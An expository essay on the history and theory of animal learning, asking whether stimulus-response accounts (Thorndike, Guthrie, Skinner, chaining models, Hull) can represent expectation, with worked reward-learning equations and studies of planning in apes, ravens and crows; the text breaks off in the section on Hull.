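# Whether stimulus-response accounts of learning can represent expectation

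## Stimulus, response and three senses of expectation

Stimulus-response theories explain learned behaviour by links between situations and what an animal or person does in them. The links strengthen or weaken with experience, especially experience of reward, and the explanation doesn't refer to what the learner expects to happen next. These theories began in American animal laboratories at the end of the nineteenth century. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts that, in the first half of the twentieth, they competed with the view that animals form expectations about their surroundings and use them to work out what to do. This rival view is closer to common sense. A child who lifts the lid of a cookie jar seems to do it because she expects a cookie. The dispute is over whether a stimulus-response theory can represent that expectation or must leave it out.

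### The vocabulary

A stimulus is anything that the learner's senses register and that can affect what it does, such as a tone, the sight of a lever, or the whole look and smell of a cage. A response is a piece of behaviour, which theorists describe sometimes as a muscle movement and sometimes by what it achieves, as in "pressing the lever". An association is a learned connection between two items, such that one tends to bring on the other. In a stimulus-response (S-R) association, a stimulus tends to bring on a response, and the association includes nothing about what follows the response.

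A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. An outcome is the particular event that follows the behaviour, with all its properties, such as the sweetness of a sucrose pellet. The same pellet can be both, but calling it a reinforcer describes only its effect on later behaviour. Thousands of reinforcers could change a learner's habits without leaving the learner any record of which events they were.

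An internal state is a condition inside the learner that, together with the present stimulus, determines what it does next. S-R theorists need not deny that learners have such states. Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist whose experiments opened the field, stated as a principle in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) that the same situation will produce the same response in the same animal. If it produces different responses on two occasions, he wrote, "the animal must have changed". Such changes include hunger and fatigue, which pass, and learning, which lasts longer. An S-R association is therefore an internal state, so evidence that a rat retains something from one day to the next is not enough to show that it expects anything.

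Psychologists also distinguish two arrangements for learning. In Pavlovian learning, one event signals another, whatever the animal does. In the standard case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at meat powder without training and came to salivate at a bell that had repeatedly accompanied the powder. In instrumental learning, the animal's act produces an event, as when a rat presses a lever and a pellet drops.

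These labels describe what the experimenter arranges, not what the animal learns. Pavlov assumed that the bell comes to excite a brain centre for the food, which in turn excites salivation. On the alternative account, the bell comes to excite the salivation centre directly, without going through the food centre. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* compares the two accounts and cites an example of a direct link in the sea hare *Aplysia*, where pairing a gentle touch on the siphon with a strong stimulus to the tail strengthens a pathway from sensation to movement. The question about expectation therefore arises for signals as well as acts, though most of the argument has been about acts.

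### The law of effect

Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. Each box opened in its own way, such as by pressing a lever or pulling a string. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes how the cats first squeezed at the bars and clawed and bit whatever they could reach, until a cat happened to do what opened the box. Over repeated trials, the useless acts died away and the cats got out sooner.

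These observations led to the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, and satisfaction accompanies or closely follows one of them, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal. The animal is then more likely to make that response when the situation returns. Under the same conditions, discomfort weakens the connection and makes the response less likely. Greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more.

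Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour rather than feeling, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. If "satisfying" just meant "strengthening the response before it", the law of effect would be true by definition. *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (Meehl, 1950) addresses this objection, along with the charge that without any appeal to pleasure or relief from tension, the law reduces to the truism that what follows a response somehow influences later responses. Thorndike's definition avoids the circularity because one can observe whether a cat seeks or shuns food before testing whether food strengthens string-pulling. Similarly, one can identify a "reinforcer" by its effect on one response and then predict its effect on another.

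Of the conditions that have to be equal, timing matters most here. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He thought a cat would learn fastest in the box with the shortest delay and would almost certainly never learn in the one with the longest. On his account, satisfaction acts on a connection the cat has only just used, rather than teaching the cat that turning the button opens the door, which it might in principle remember despite the delay.

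In Thorndike's law of effect, the reward stamps in the link between situation and response but is not part of that link, a point readers often miss. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, compares the reward to a catalyst. Thorndike's animals did not associate the situation with satisfaction, or the act with its result, and they did not come to expect anything. Hearst writes that, loosely speaking, they came to "feel like" making a certain response in a certain place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy blurs this point by saying that the cats learned a connection between the lever and the door. A cat that had learned this connection would know something about the consequences of its act, and Thorndike concluded from watching his cats that they had no such knowledge.

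Thorndike extended the conclusion to people. He rejected a doctrine, popular in his day, that the idea of an act or of its result tends by itself to produce the act, and he argued that his laws account for all learning. He still gave thoughts a role. In one of his examples, a man in church sees others take off their hats. The sight calls up, by habit, the thought "hat off", and that thought calls up, also by habit, the movement of his hand. The thought is another stimulus in the chain, and its only power comes from past training. Later S-R theorists would try to use this role for thoughts to bring expectation back into their accounts.

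Thorndike later revised the law of effect. He had paired it with a law of exercise, which held that repetition alone also strengthens a connection. Around 1930 he tested this by having blindfolded people try to draw four-inch lines hundreds of times without feedback. Hearst reports that the lengths they drew most often did not become more frequent, whereas people who were told the true length of each line improved. Thorndike also withdrew the half of the law of effect concerned with discomfort, having found that punishment did little to weaken a response, though Hearst doubts that he matched his punishments fairly against his rewards. Neither change made the reward part of the connection between stimulus and response. The half concerned with reward has lasted, and *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) still treats as foundational the principle that rewards strengthen the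 behaviours they follow. It argues, however, that this principle hides two effects, since rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent and, less certainly, less variable.

### A rat, a lever and spoiled sucrose

Stimulus-response theories and theories that appeal to expectation can both explain why a rewarded rat keeps pressing a lever. Telling them apart requires a case where their predictions differ. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports such a case.

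A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers sucrose pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away and gives the rat sucrose followed by a drug that causes nausea, until the rat refuses the sucrose. Later the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers sucrose. Psychologists call the second step outcome devaluation and the third an extinction test.

Each detail of the design rules out a simpler explanation. The rat is made ill away from the lever, so it cannot associate the illness with the lever or with pressing. The test withholds sucrose because, if a rat pressed, tasted the food it now dislikes and then pressed less, the law of effect alone would explain the drop. The drug might also dull a rat's behaviour in general, so the experimenter needs a comparison group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton,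 2021) describes the usual one, in which other rats get the same food and the same drug but on separate days, so that they have been just as ill but still like the food.

What should a bare S-R link lead the rat to do? Thorndike wrote no equation, but a very simple one in the spirit of his law makes the reasoning exact. Let *w* be the strength of the link between the sight of the lever and pressing, and let the rat's readiness to press depend on *w*. Whenever the rat presses and an outcome follows, *w* changes by

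Δ*w* = α × *u*,

where *u* is how satisfying the outcome is at that moment and α sets the speed of learning. During training *u* is positive and *w* climbs. The nausea then turns *u* for sucrose negative. But *w* changes only when the rat presses in front of the lever and something follows, and during the nausea phase there is no lever and no pressing. When the lever comes back, *w* stands exactly where training left it.

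The rat should therefore start pressing as briskly as the rats in the comparison group, even though it would now refuse the food. This prediction covers only the start of the test, because unrewarded pressing tends to die out. S-R theories include some rule by which *w* then falls, but it should fall at the same rate in both groups. If the groups differ from the first minutes, something other than *w* is causing the difference.

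An S-R theorist might cite Thorndike's principle and answer that the animal has changed, which is true, since it now dislikes sucrose. But sucrose is not part of the bare S-R link, so the link gives that dislike no way to affect the pressing. *Investigating habits* makes the same argument, that a reflex with no representation of the outcome should not respond to a change in the outcome.

### Value, outcome and belief

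To say that the rat "expects sucrose" could mean at least three things, and they differ in what they would let the rat do.

The thinnest sense is a value expectation, a learned estimate of how much good or bad is to come. The lever, or the act of pressing it, acquires something like a score. *What can associative learning do for planning?* uses a model of this type, in which some stimuli have inborn values, and animals choose to maximise total value and can develop expectations of the value of future states. A rat with such scores could prefer a rich lever to a poor one, or work to turn on a light that had itself become valuable. This is more than a bare link provides, but the score does not specify which event will bring the good. If the experimenter swapped the sucrose for a different pellet that the rat liked exactly as much, the score would still be correct, so the swap would not violate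 the expectation. If the rat simply stored the score during training, the score would also fail to reflect the spoiling of the sucrose, because it would still be at its old level when the lever returned.

An outcome expectation specifies the event. The rat is in a state that represents sucrose as the result of pressing, and it can combine this state with how much it wants sucrose now. If it wanted sucrose less, it could press less as soon as it saw the lever again, before any new experience of pressing. It would also have grounds for surprise at the swapped pellet. Without the combination, a representation of sucrose would make no difference to the test, because a bare stimulus-response link would still control pressing.

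A belief is a state that can be true or false of the world and that guides action together with what the agent wants. Whether an outcome expectation is a belief depends on its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes associating green with toucans, where one thought tends to call up the other, from thinking that a certain toucan is green, which attributes a colour to a bird. Only the thought about the bird can be mistaken. Similarly, the idea of pressing might call up the idea of sucrose in the rat, more or less strongly, without the rat believing that pressing *produces* sucrose.

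If the rat believed that pressing the lever produces sucrose, its belief would become false as soon as someone disconnected the lever. The rat could also, in principle, combine this belief with others, for example by leaving the lever alone after learning in some other way that the machine was empty. But in the spoiled-sucrose test, a rat that merely associates pressing with sucrose could behave exactly like a rat that has a belief about the lever. Less pressing would be evidence against a bare stimulus-response link and against a stored score, but it would not by itself establish belief.

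### Predicting behaviour and representing expectation

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions. The first is whether a theory can predict what the learner does. The second is whether it represents the learner's expectation, meaning that it includes a state of the learner that stands for what will happen.

A theory can predict behaviour well without including a state of expectation. Blaisdell's behaviourist answer to why the chicken crossed the road is that it had crossed many times before and a satisfying outcome had followed each time. That may predict the next crossing perfectly well, but it includes nothing about what the chicken expects on the far side. One could also write a rule for the spoiled sucrose, such as that rats press less for any food that has since made them ill. If rats do behave that way, the rule will predict it, but it only relates one set of observations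 to another. It leaves out whatever in the rat connects them, which some behaviourists regard as a virtue.

Saying that the rat has an expectation predicts nothing unless we also say what the rat wants and how wanting and expecting produce movement. The lever test is valuable because it bears on both questions. The stimulus-response link alone does not include sucrose, so it yields a definite prediction that could be false.

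The main positions divide along these lines:

- Edwin Guthrie held that a movement becomes linked to whatever stimuli accompany it, which leaves expectation no work to do.
- B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement and kept expectations out of the explanation on principle.
- Clark Hull admitted inner quantities, among them habit strength, drive and incentive in the list given by *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, and tried to build foresight out of habits; *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* recalls that he called one of his papers "Knowledge and purpose as habit mechanisms".
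- Patrick Suppes, a philosopher, argued mathematically that S-R learning can come to match any machine with a finite number of internal states.
- Edward Tolman took the rat to learn what leads to what, and called this knowledge an expectancy.
- Many present-day learning theorists, Bouton among them, recognise both habits, which run on S-R links, and goal-directed actions, which depend on the current value of their outcomes.
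- On a further view, which draws on mathematical models of learning from reward, the stored value of an act is already an expectation, though one with no particular event in it.

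## Explaining learned behaviour without expectation

### Guthrie and the string-pulling rats

In 1937 Edward Tolman published an account of rats that had learned to draw in a pan of food by pulling a string. He believed the rats had formed an expectation, and he argued that conditioning could not explain what they did. In his version of the conditioning account, food is the original stimulus, eating is the response to it, and the string becomes a substitute for the food. The rats should then have tried to eat the string, or done something close to eating, but they seized it and pulled.

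Later that year, Guthrie answered in *Tolman on Associative Learning* that Tolman had picked the wrong stimuli and responses. He listed what a hungry rat will do before any training with the string. It will eat from a pan, and if someone gently draws the pan away while the rat's foot is on the edge, the rat pulls back. If the pan moves further, the rat scrabbles after it and catches the string in its mouth or paw. It will pick up a string smeared with food, and it will seize and pull a string that someone jiggles. The only thing it won't do is haul in a pan that is already out of reach, so this is all a theory of learning has to explain.

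The experimenter trained the rat by enticing it to pull the string. He or she let the rat eat, slowly drew the pan away, and let the rat drag it back. After several rounds, the experimenter moved the pan out of reach while the rat was still scrabbling, and sometimes the rat caught the string and pulled. The experimenter increased the distance in stages to 50 centimetres. Each time the rat was enticed to pull, it was hungry and the string was in front of it. According to Guthrie's principle, the pull became linked to both, so hunger and the sight of the string were eventually enough to produce it without enticement.

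In Thorndike's theory a reward strengthens the link between stimulus and response, whereas in Guthrie's the food protects that link by removing the hunger. Once the rat has eaten its fill, it can't do anything else while both hungry and facing the string, so pulling remains the last thing it did in those circumstances. It will pull again when the same combination returns, perhaps weeks later. If the string were so long that the rat tired and wandered off before reaching the food, the string would become linked to wandering off.

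What if the rat gets only a nibble? Then it starts to salivate and chew, some of this activity carries over to the next trial, and the rat pulls with a "set to eat". By "set" Guthrie meant the saliva and the eating movements, and nothing more mysterious. He was happy for Tolman to call this an expectation, provided that Tolman did not credit rats with expectations that involve language. (Clark Hull and his followers would build a whole theory of foresight on small anticipatory responses of this kind.)

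He also based an argument on mistakes. He had noticed that many of his own learned reactions to signals were highly inappropriate, and he could find no place for them in Tolman's list of the kinds of learning, which seemed to cover only "very nice and very wise people". A theory of linked movements can explain foolish habits, because the link forms whether or not the movement does any good.

In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), Tolman conceded that conditioning could start from several stimuli and responses, and that people and animals learn a lot of stupid things. But he disagreed about the order of events. Watching the rats had given him the feeling, which he admitted was "pretty awful anthropomorphism", that a rat first pulled the string in *because* it had just got the expectation. He used "expectation" to mean a set for a particular sequence of objects in the environment, which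 required neither words nor consciousness. He added that Guthrie could not explain latent learning, in which animals learn while making correct responses hardly more often than wrong ones. If psychology had to have a single principle, he thought it would be easier to treat "dumb" conditioning as a poor sort of expectation than to derive expectation from conditioning.

Guthrie used the word "set" for a readiness to eat, which includes no connection between the string and the pan, whereas Tolman's set concerns what leads to what. The string-pulling rats don't show which theory is right, because they were enticed to pull the string before they first pulled it unaided, and both theories then predict the unaided pull. Better evidence against Guthrie would be a rat that pulled a string without ever having been induced to make that movement, or a trained rat that stopped pulling after learning,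 away from the string, that the pan held nothing it wanted.

### Skinner's case against inner causes

Guthrie explained the pull by the rat's past, but he still assumed a link inside the rat between stimulus and response. B. F. Skinner proposed to explain behaviour without either the link or an expectation. He called the inner causes that everyday psychology appeals to "explanatory fictions" and made two arguments against them, most accessibly in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953).

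One objection to explaining behaviour by inner states such as expectation is that many of these explanations are circular. If "thirsty" means only that a man tends to drink, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" describes the drinking twice. Similarly, if the only evidence that a rat expects food is that it presses the lever, then "it presses because it expects food" adds nothing to "it presses". Skinner thought such phrases were harmful because they sound like explanations, so people stop looking for one.

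Skinner's other argument grants that inner states exist but holds that they are irrelevant to what he called a functional analysis, which relates behaviour to conditions outside the organism. For example, someone deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If the deprivation reliably determines the thirst, and the thirst reliably determines the drinking, then the deprivation reliably determines the drinking, and an investigator can relate the two without studying the thirst. To change how much the animal drinks, the investigator has to change the deprivation anyway, since nobody can adjust thirst directly.

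Skinner explained learned behaviour by its history of reinforcement instead of by expectation. We say that a man opens drawers and lifts newspapers because he is looking for his glasses, as if glasses he has not yet found could cause his search. Skinner would say he does these things because they have turned up glasses in the past. "Behaviorism at Fifty" (1963) describes a class that watched Skinner train a hungry pigeon to turn in a circle by rewarding closer and closer approximations with food. Some students wrote that the bird had come to expect food for the right behaviour, or hoped that something would bring the food back. Skinner replied that they had observed food following when the bird turned, and the bird then turning more. He thought the students were describing what they would have expected and hoped in the pigeon's place.

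The present situation affects behaviour through what Skinner called a discriminative stimulus, a stimulus in whose presence a response has produced reinforcement. If pecking a key brings grain when a lamp is green but never when it is red, the pigeon comes to peck mostly when it is green. Skinner said that the green light sets the occasion for pecking, given what has followed pecking under green light before, where others might say that the bird has learned from the green light that grain is available.

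Skinner also counted thoughts and feelings as real. They are private events, which happen inside a person's skin where only that person can observe them, such as a toothache or a sentence spoken silently. He treated thinking as more behaviour. If a woman waiting for a bus says to herself "it'll be here in a minute", that silent remark is something she does. It may influence what she does next, but it comes from her history just as her waiting does, so the explanation must go back to that history. Howard Rachlin, a later behaviourist, also kept the mental words, but he applied them to patterns of behaviour spread over long periods.

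Strictly speaking, Skinner was not a stimulus-response (S-R) psychologist, though people often class him as one. A stimulus elicits a reflex, as dust in the eye elicits a blink. Skinner held that lever pressing and most other everyday acts are operants, which the organism emits without any particular stimulus eliciting them. He grouped operants by their effect, so a press with the left paw and a press with the nose are the same operant if both move the lever. He measured an operant's strength by how often it occurs, whereas an S-R theorist would have measured the strength of a connection. His basic unit consists of the occasion, the response and the consequence. A bare S-R association leaves out the consequence. Skinner included it in his description of the animal's history, but did not posit a representation of it in the animal.

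The circularity argument is sound only against inner states inferred from the one act they are supposed to explain, so it does not justify leaving out expectation altogether. In 1959 Neal Miller, a psychologist of Hull's school, showed the problem with skipping the middle link between cause and behaviour. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting salt solution, and can measure the result by how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking. Relating each cause directly to each effect requires nine separate laws. With thirst as the middle link, six are enough, and the theory also predicts that the three measures will rise and fall together. Skinner was right to infer that the first link determines the last, but it may be impossible to discover or write down the resulting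 law without the middle one.

The spoiled sucrose shows a related weakness in Skinner's account. The rat's history includes both lever presses followed by sucrose and sucrose followed by illness, and Skinner could cite either. His framework does not specify how they combine when they involve different behaviour in different places, so it can accommodate whatever the rat does at the lever after the fact. Guthrie's and Thorndike's links at least yield a prediction beforehand.

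Still, the approach had some striking successes against claims of intelligence. Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees had stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana, apparently through insight. Robert Epstein and colleagues, working in Skinner's tradition, trained pigeons to push a box to a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana was out of reach and a box was off to the side, the birds combined the two acts. *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024) recounts that their behaviour looked very similar to the chimpanzees', and that the study has been a problem for research on animal insight ever since. The article argues, however, that some cases of animal insight resist an associative explanation.

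### Stored values in place of foresight

The present-day form of the argument builds on Skinner's idea of conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in its own right. A dog that has often heard a click before being fed, for example, will learn new tricks just to hear the click. Skinner used this idea to explain sequences of acts, in which each act produces a stimulus that rewards it and sets the occasion for the next. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) turned the idea, which Skinner had stated without equations, into a mathematical model called "chaining", after him. *A-learning* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2020) renamed the model and extended it to a wide range of laboratory findings. Unlike Skinner's account, the model represents what the animal has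 learned as numbers stored inside the animal.

The model learns from experiences of the form *s* → *b* → *s*′: the animal meets stimulus *s*, does *b*, and then meets stimulus *s*′. It keeps two kinds of number. The stimulus-response value *v*(*s* → *b*) is an estimate of what it is worth to do *b* when *s* is present. This corresponds to the strength of Thorndike's link. The stimulus value *w*(*s*) measures how rewarding *s* has itself become, which is its power as a conditioned reinforcer. A third quantity, *u*(*s*′), is the inborn value of a stimulus, positive for food and negative for pain. After each experience both learned numbers change:

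Δ*v*(*s* → *b*) = α<sub>v</sub> [*u*(*s*′) + *w*(*s*′) − *v*(*s* → *b*)]

Δ*w*(*s*) = α<sub>w</sub> [*u*(*s*′) + *w*(*s*′) − *w*(*s*)]

The two α's are learning rates between 0 and 1. The bracket in each equation is the difference between the next stimulus's actual worth and the worth predicted from the stored number, so each update moves the number part of the way towards the actual worth. The equations are closely related to temporal-difference learning, a family of methods from computer science.

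The choice rule turns values into behaviour. The probability of doing *b* when *s* is present is

Pr(*s* → *b*) = e<sup>β*v*(*s* → *b*)</sup> / Σ e<sup>β*v*(*s* → *b*′)</sup>,

where the sum runs over everything the animal might do, *b* included. When β is zero, the animal picks at random. When β is large, it nearly always does whatever has the highest value. Only *v* appears in the choice rule. The stimulus values affect behaviour indirectly, through what they add to *v*.

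A two-step chain shows how the mechanism works. Pressing a lever turns on a light, and approaching the light produces food worth 10. The light has no inborn value, both learning rates are 0.5, and every learned value starts at 0.

On trial 1 the rat happens to press, and the light comes on. The light has no value yet, so the value of pressing stays at 0. The rat approaches the light and gets the food. The value of approaching rises by 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, and so does the value of the light. On trial 2 the rat presses and again gets only the light, but the light now has a value of 5, so the value of pressing rises by 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5. Pressing has gained value from the food through the light, even though food never directly followed it.

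| After trial | *v*(lever → press) | *v*(light → approach) | *w*(light) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.875 | 9.375 | 9.375 |

All three numbers approach 10. Suppose β is 1 and the only alternative to pressing is rearing up, which ends the trial without reward and keeps a value of 0. The rat presses half the time at first. After trial 2 it presses with probability e<sup>2.5</sup>/(e<sup>2.5</sup> + 1), or about 92 per cent.

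The 2.5 attached to pressing contains no reference to the light, and the 5 attached to the light contains none to food, though an observer would naturally say that this rat presses the lever to get the light and wants the light for the sake of the food. Every entry in the table would be the same if water worth 10 had replaced the food throughout. The numbers do not separate how good the outcome is from how likely it is. A light valued at 5 may have come once before food worth 10 or hundreds of times before food worth 5. Its value would also fluctuate around 5 if food worth 10 followed it on half of all trials.

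The model can nevertheless produce some behaviour that looks like disappointed expectation. If food fails to appear after trial 4, the bracketed difference in the equation for approaching is 0 − 9.375. Enquist and colleagues suggest that a negative difference might make an animal more likely to search, or to attack a neighbour who could have stolen the food, and that bigger disappointments should provoke stronger reactions. Ghirlanda and colleagues accept that the model involves an expectation of a specific value, though not of a specific stimulus. The best-developed theory of this kind therefore still includes expectations of value, unless one refuses to call a stored value an expectation.

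It also removes some older reasons for rejecting S-R learning. In an experiment that Hammond published in 1980, rats that pressed a lever for water pressed less once they also received free water. An S-R theory can explain this without assuming the rats noticed that the water no longer depended on pressing. The free water doesn't change the link between lever and press, but it arrives while the lever is in view and the rat is doing something else, so it raises the value of doing something else. With β at 1, a rat that values pressing at 3 and other behaviour at 1 presses about 88 per cent of the time. If free water raises the value of other behaviour to 3, pressing falls to 50 per cent, even though the value of pressing is still 3.

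The model also explains persistence without assuming that animals learn to expect an eventual reward. Animals that have received food for only some of their responses keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that received it every time. In the model, the sights and sounds of an unrewarded press acquire value of their own during training, because another press and a reward soon follow. When the food stops for good, those sights and sounds continue to reward the press for a while.

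The chief limit on chaining is time. The animal has to reach the reward before earlier steps can gain value, and at first it can do so only by luck. Enquist and colleagues calculate that if a task requires the right sequence of *l* acts from a repertoire of *m*, and every mistake sends the animal back to the beginning, learning takes at least about *m<sup>l</sup>* attempts. Four steps with ten possible acts would take about 10,000. The number falls steeply if the animal sometimes starts near the end, as when a young squirrel finds a nut whose shell has already cracked. Inborn tendencies that narrow what the animal tries also reduce it, and animal trainers reduce it by teaching the last step first. Anyone who explains a clever performance by chaining therefore has to show that the animal had the necessary experience.

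### Simulated apes and ravens

In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind tried to explain the results of two well-known planning studies through associative learning. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get a reward out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among the working tool and three useless objects. The ape left the room, and the experimenters removed whatever it had not taken. One or fourteen hours later, it could return and use the tool if it had brought it back. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens similar problems. The birds learned to drop a stone into a box for food and to trade a bottle cap with a human. They later had to pick the stone or the cap 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some tests, the choices included a small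 piece of food. Both teams concluded that their animals planned flexibly for the future.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure, using the chaining equations with the same settings throughout: a learning rate of 0.2, β at 1, the good reward worth 6 and the small one worth 2. The simulated animals began with equal values for useful and useless objects. Lind left out the real animals' rich histories, except for everyday skills such as holding objects and moving between rooms. Most of the difference in value came from the training inside each experiment. The ravens had at least 35 practice trials with the bottle cap, and they had handled the useless objects for five minutes without any reward, which Lind counted as five unrewarded experiences. By the first test the cap, unlike the useless objects, was a strong conditioned reinforcer. The simulated ravens chose the cap because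 it already had value for them, without representing the trade to come.

The simulations reproduced the main pattern of results. Animals preferred the working object, and ravens did better than apes, which had less practice and no unrewarded sessions with the useless objects. The apes improved over the first two experiments and dropped back when the tool changed. The ravens passed up the small food reward, and both the real and simulated birds came close to perfect when the delay was removed. Lind also ran the simulations without stimulus values, using only S-R values, and they failed badly. Picking up a tool never brings food immediately, so the value of doing so never grew, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small reward. Even a sceptical account of these studies therefore needs more than S-R associations.

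The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, which might reflect their long experience with people and objects. It also predicted too small a drop in one of the bottle-cap tests. A more serious misfit came in the apes' fourth experiment, which Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out simple conditioning. The ape was rewarded for bringing the tool back but had no use for it. The two new apes returned with the right tool on 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation produced. Lind replied that a higher cost for carrying the tool would shrink the gap, and that a long delay with no clear connection between tool and reward might make the task hard to learn. Both points are reasonable, but he made them after seeing the result, and two apes are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

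He claimed only that nobody can rule out an associative explanation of the two studies, and the simulations support that claim. They don't show that the apes and ravens actually learned by association, since he compared averages, had no information about the animals' starting values and did not test a rival model that includes planning. The animals also received rewards for correct choices throughout the tests, so they could keep learning which object led to a reward.

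### Crows with several useful tools

If an animal picks a tool because of the tool's accumulated value, it should make mistakes when several tools are equally valuable but only one will solve the upcoming problem. Dickerson, Ainge and Seed found in 2018 that children under five make such mistakes. After seeing a problem, the children chose at random between two attractive objects, only one of which would solve it, even though they could remember which problem they had seen.

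Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, built an experiment for crows on this principle. The team included people who had argued for and against generous readings of animal planning, and they preregistered the design. The crows learned to use a stick to get meat from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to work a food dispenser. In the main procedure, a crow looked at one baited apparatus for a minute and then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later, it had to choose among the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a bit of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus.

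The crows practised this routine only with the tube. When the tube held meat, the right choice was the stick. When it held apple, which they liked less, and meat was among the choices, the right choice was to take the meat at once. The team then tested them with the platform and the dispenser, which they had never encountered in this routine. If the crows relied on accumulated value, they should have taken the stick, the tool that had most often led to a reward in training.

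Nine crows started, but three failed the early tool training and two more failed the routine. Of the four that reached the test, one chose correctly on 9 of 10 trials, two on 7 and one on 3. Random choice among the five objects would average 2 out of 10. No crow took the ball or the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options, and the three highest-scoring birds still beat chance.

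The chaining model in its basic form cannot explain choices that depend on which apparatus the crow saw earlier. When the crow faces the five objects, the scene is the same whichever apparatus it saw five minutes before. Fixed values would therefore give it the same probability *p* of taking the stone, and the same probability *q* of taking the hook, on both kinds of trial. Over five trials of each kind, the expected score is 5*p* + 5*q*, which cannot exceed 5 because *p* and *q* cannot add up to more than 1.

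The results are less impressive when compared with chance between the stone and the hook than with chance among five objects. A bird that ignored the stick and chose evenly between stone and hook would score 9 or more about once in a hundred tests, and 7 or more about once in six. One crow clearly beats that standard, but the two that scored 7 do not. The platform and dispenser trials also alternated, so a bird that simply switched away from the tool it had just used could do well without remembering the apparatus. The design does rule out success by the opposite habit, repeating whichever choice was last rewarded.

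In 2021 de Mahy, Esteve and Santariello published a critical comment, "New test, old problems". Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) defended the experiment in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* and argued that the crows are excellent candidates for stricter tests of mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. The original paper had already conceded that some kind of associative learning might explain the crows' choices, but described this as unlikely.

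The obvious way to extend an associative account is to add memory. If a trace of the platform lasts for five minutes, it can act as part of the present stimulus, and the crow had already learned to pick up stones when it saw the platform. Enquist and colleagues allow for such extensions, in which values attach to sequences of stimuli or to remembered episodes. But they also caution that the general-purpose memory of most animals is short. Even Clark's nutcracker, a bird that can remember for months where it hid its seeds, forgets the colour of a light after about a minute.

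Food-hiding jays, which Lind left out of his simulations, provide some evidence that memory greatly extends what associative models can explain. Several other claims about planning also come from these birds, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes that scrub jays stored food in places where they could expect no breakfast, but that the finding did not replicate in Canada jays. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) formalised 28 published experiments on memory or planning in such birds. Its model reproduced their results without simulating the future, using only hunger, reward learning and an associative memory of what the bird had hidden, where and when.

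With memory added, the theory no longer predicts that the crow will take the stick. The disagreement is then about how remembering the platform affects the crow's choice. The memory might trigger taking a stone as a learned response to a cue, or it might lead the crow to anticipate a platform that a stone will collapse. Boeckle and colleagues proposed an experiment that could distinguish these possibilities, in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus before choosing. A crow that responds only to the remembered cue should still take the stone, while a crow that anticipates using the stone should take the apple instead.

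## Treating expectation as an internal response

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, thought that anticipations are real and are themselves responses, so he would have accepted that a crow can both respond to a cue and anticipate using its stone. On his account, an animal learns to make part of its response to food before the food arrives, and the feel of making that partial response then guides what the animal does next.

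In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull took up the old question of how an animal can respond to an event that has not happened yet and so cannot stimulate it. He proposed that the animal responds to something present inside its own body that takes the place of the absent event. Gondra (2009), drawing on Hull's manuscripts, dates the idea of an anticipatory goal response to the same year. Hull was then trying to explain how a goal attracts an animal, a principle he had met in the rival Gestalt school of psychology.

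### A rat in a T-maze

Hull's *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937) sets out the theory like a geometry textbook, with eighteen definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems. The postulates, which do not mention consciousness, cover topics such as how long the effect of a stimulus lasts, how stimuli become linked to responses, how those links weaken, and the fact that an animal's own movements stimulate it.

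In Hull's theory, responses come to occur earlier because a stimulus leaves a trace in the nervous system that fades gradually. Suppose a dog hears a tone, and a few seconds later something hurts it and it jumps away. The jump becomes linked to the faint trace that the tone has left by then. When the tone next sounds, the trace is at its strongest, and Hull assumed that a strong trace will produce whatever response a fainter one has come to produce. The dog therefore jumps as soon as the tone begins and escapes the injury, and an observer would say that it foresaw the pain.

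The whole act of eating cannot move earlier in this way. Suppose a hungry rat is running through a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the right arm and nothing at the end of the left. The rat cannot swallow the food before reaching it, but it can salivate and make small chewing movements while it runs. Hull called this detachable part of eating the fractional anticipatory goal reaction and wrote it *r*<sub>G</sub>, with *R*<sub>G</sub> for the complete response.

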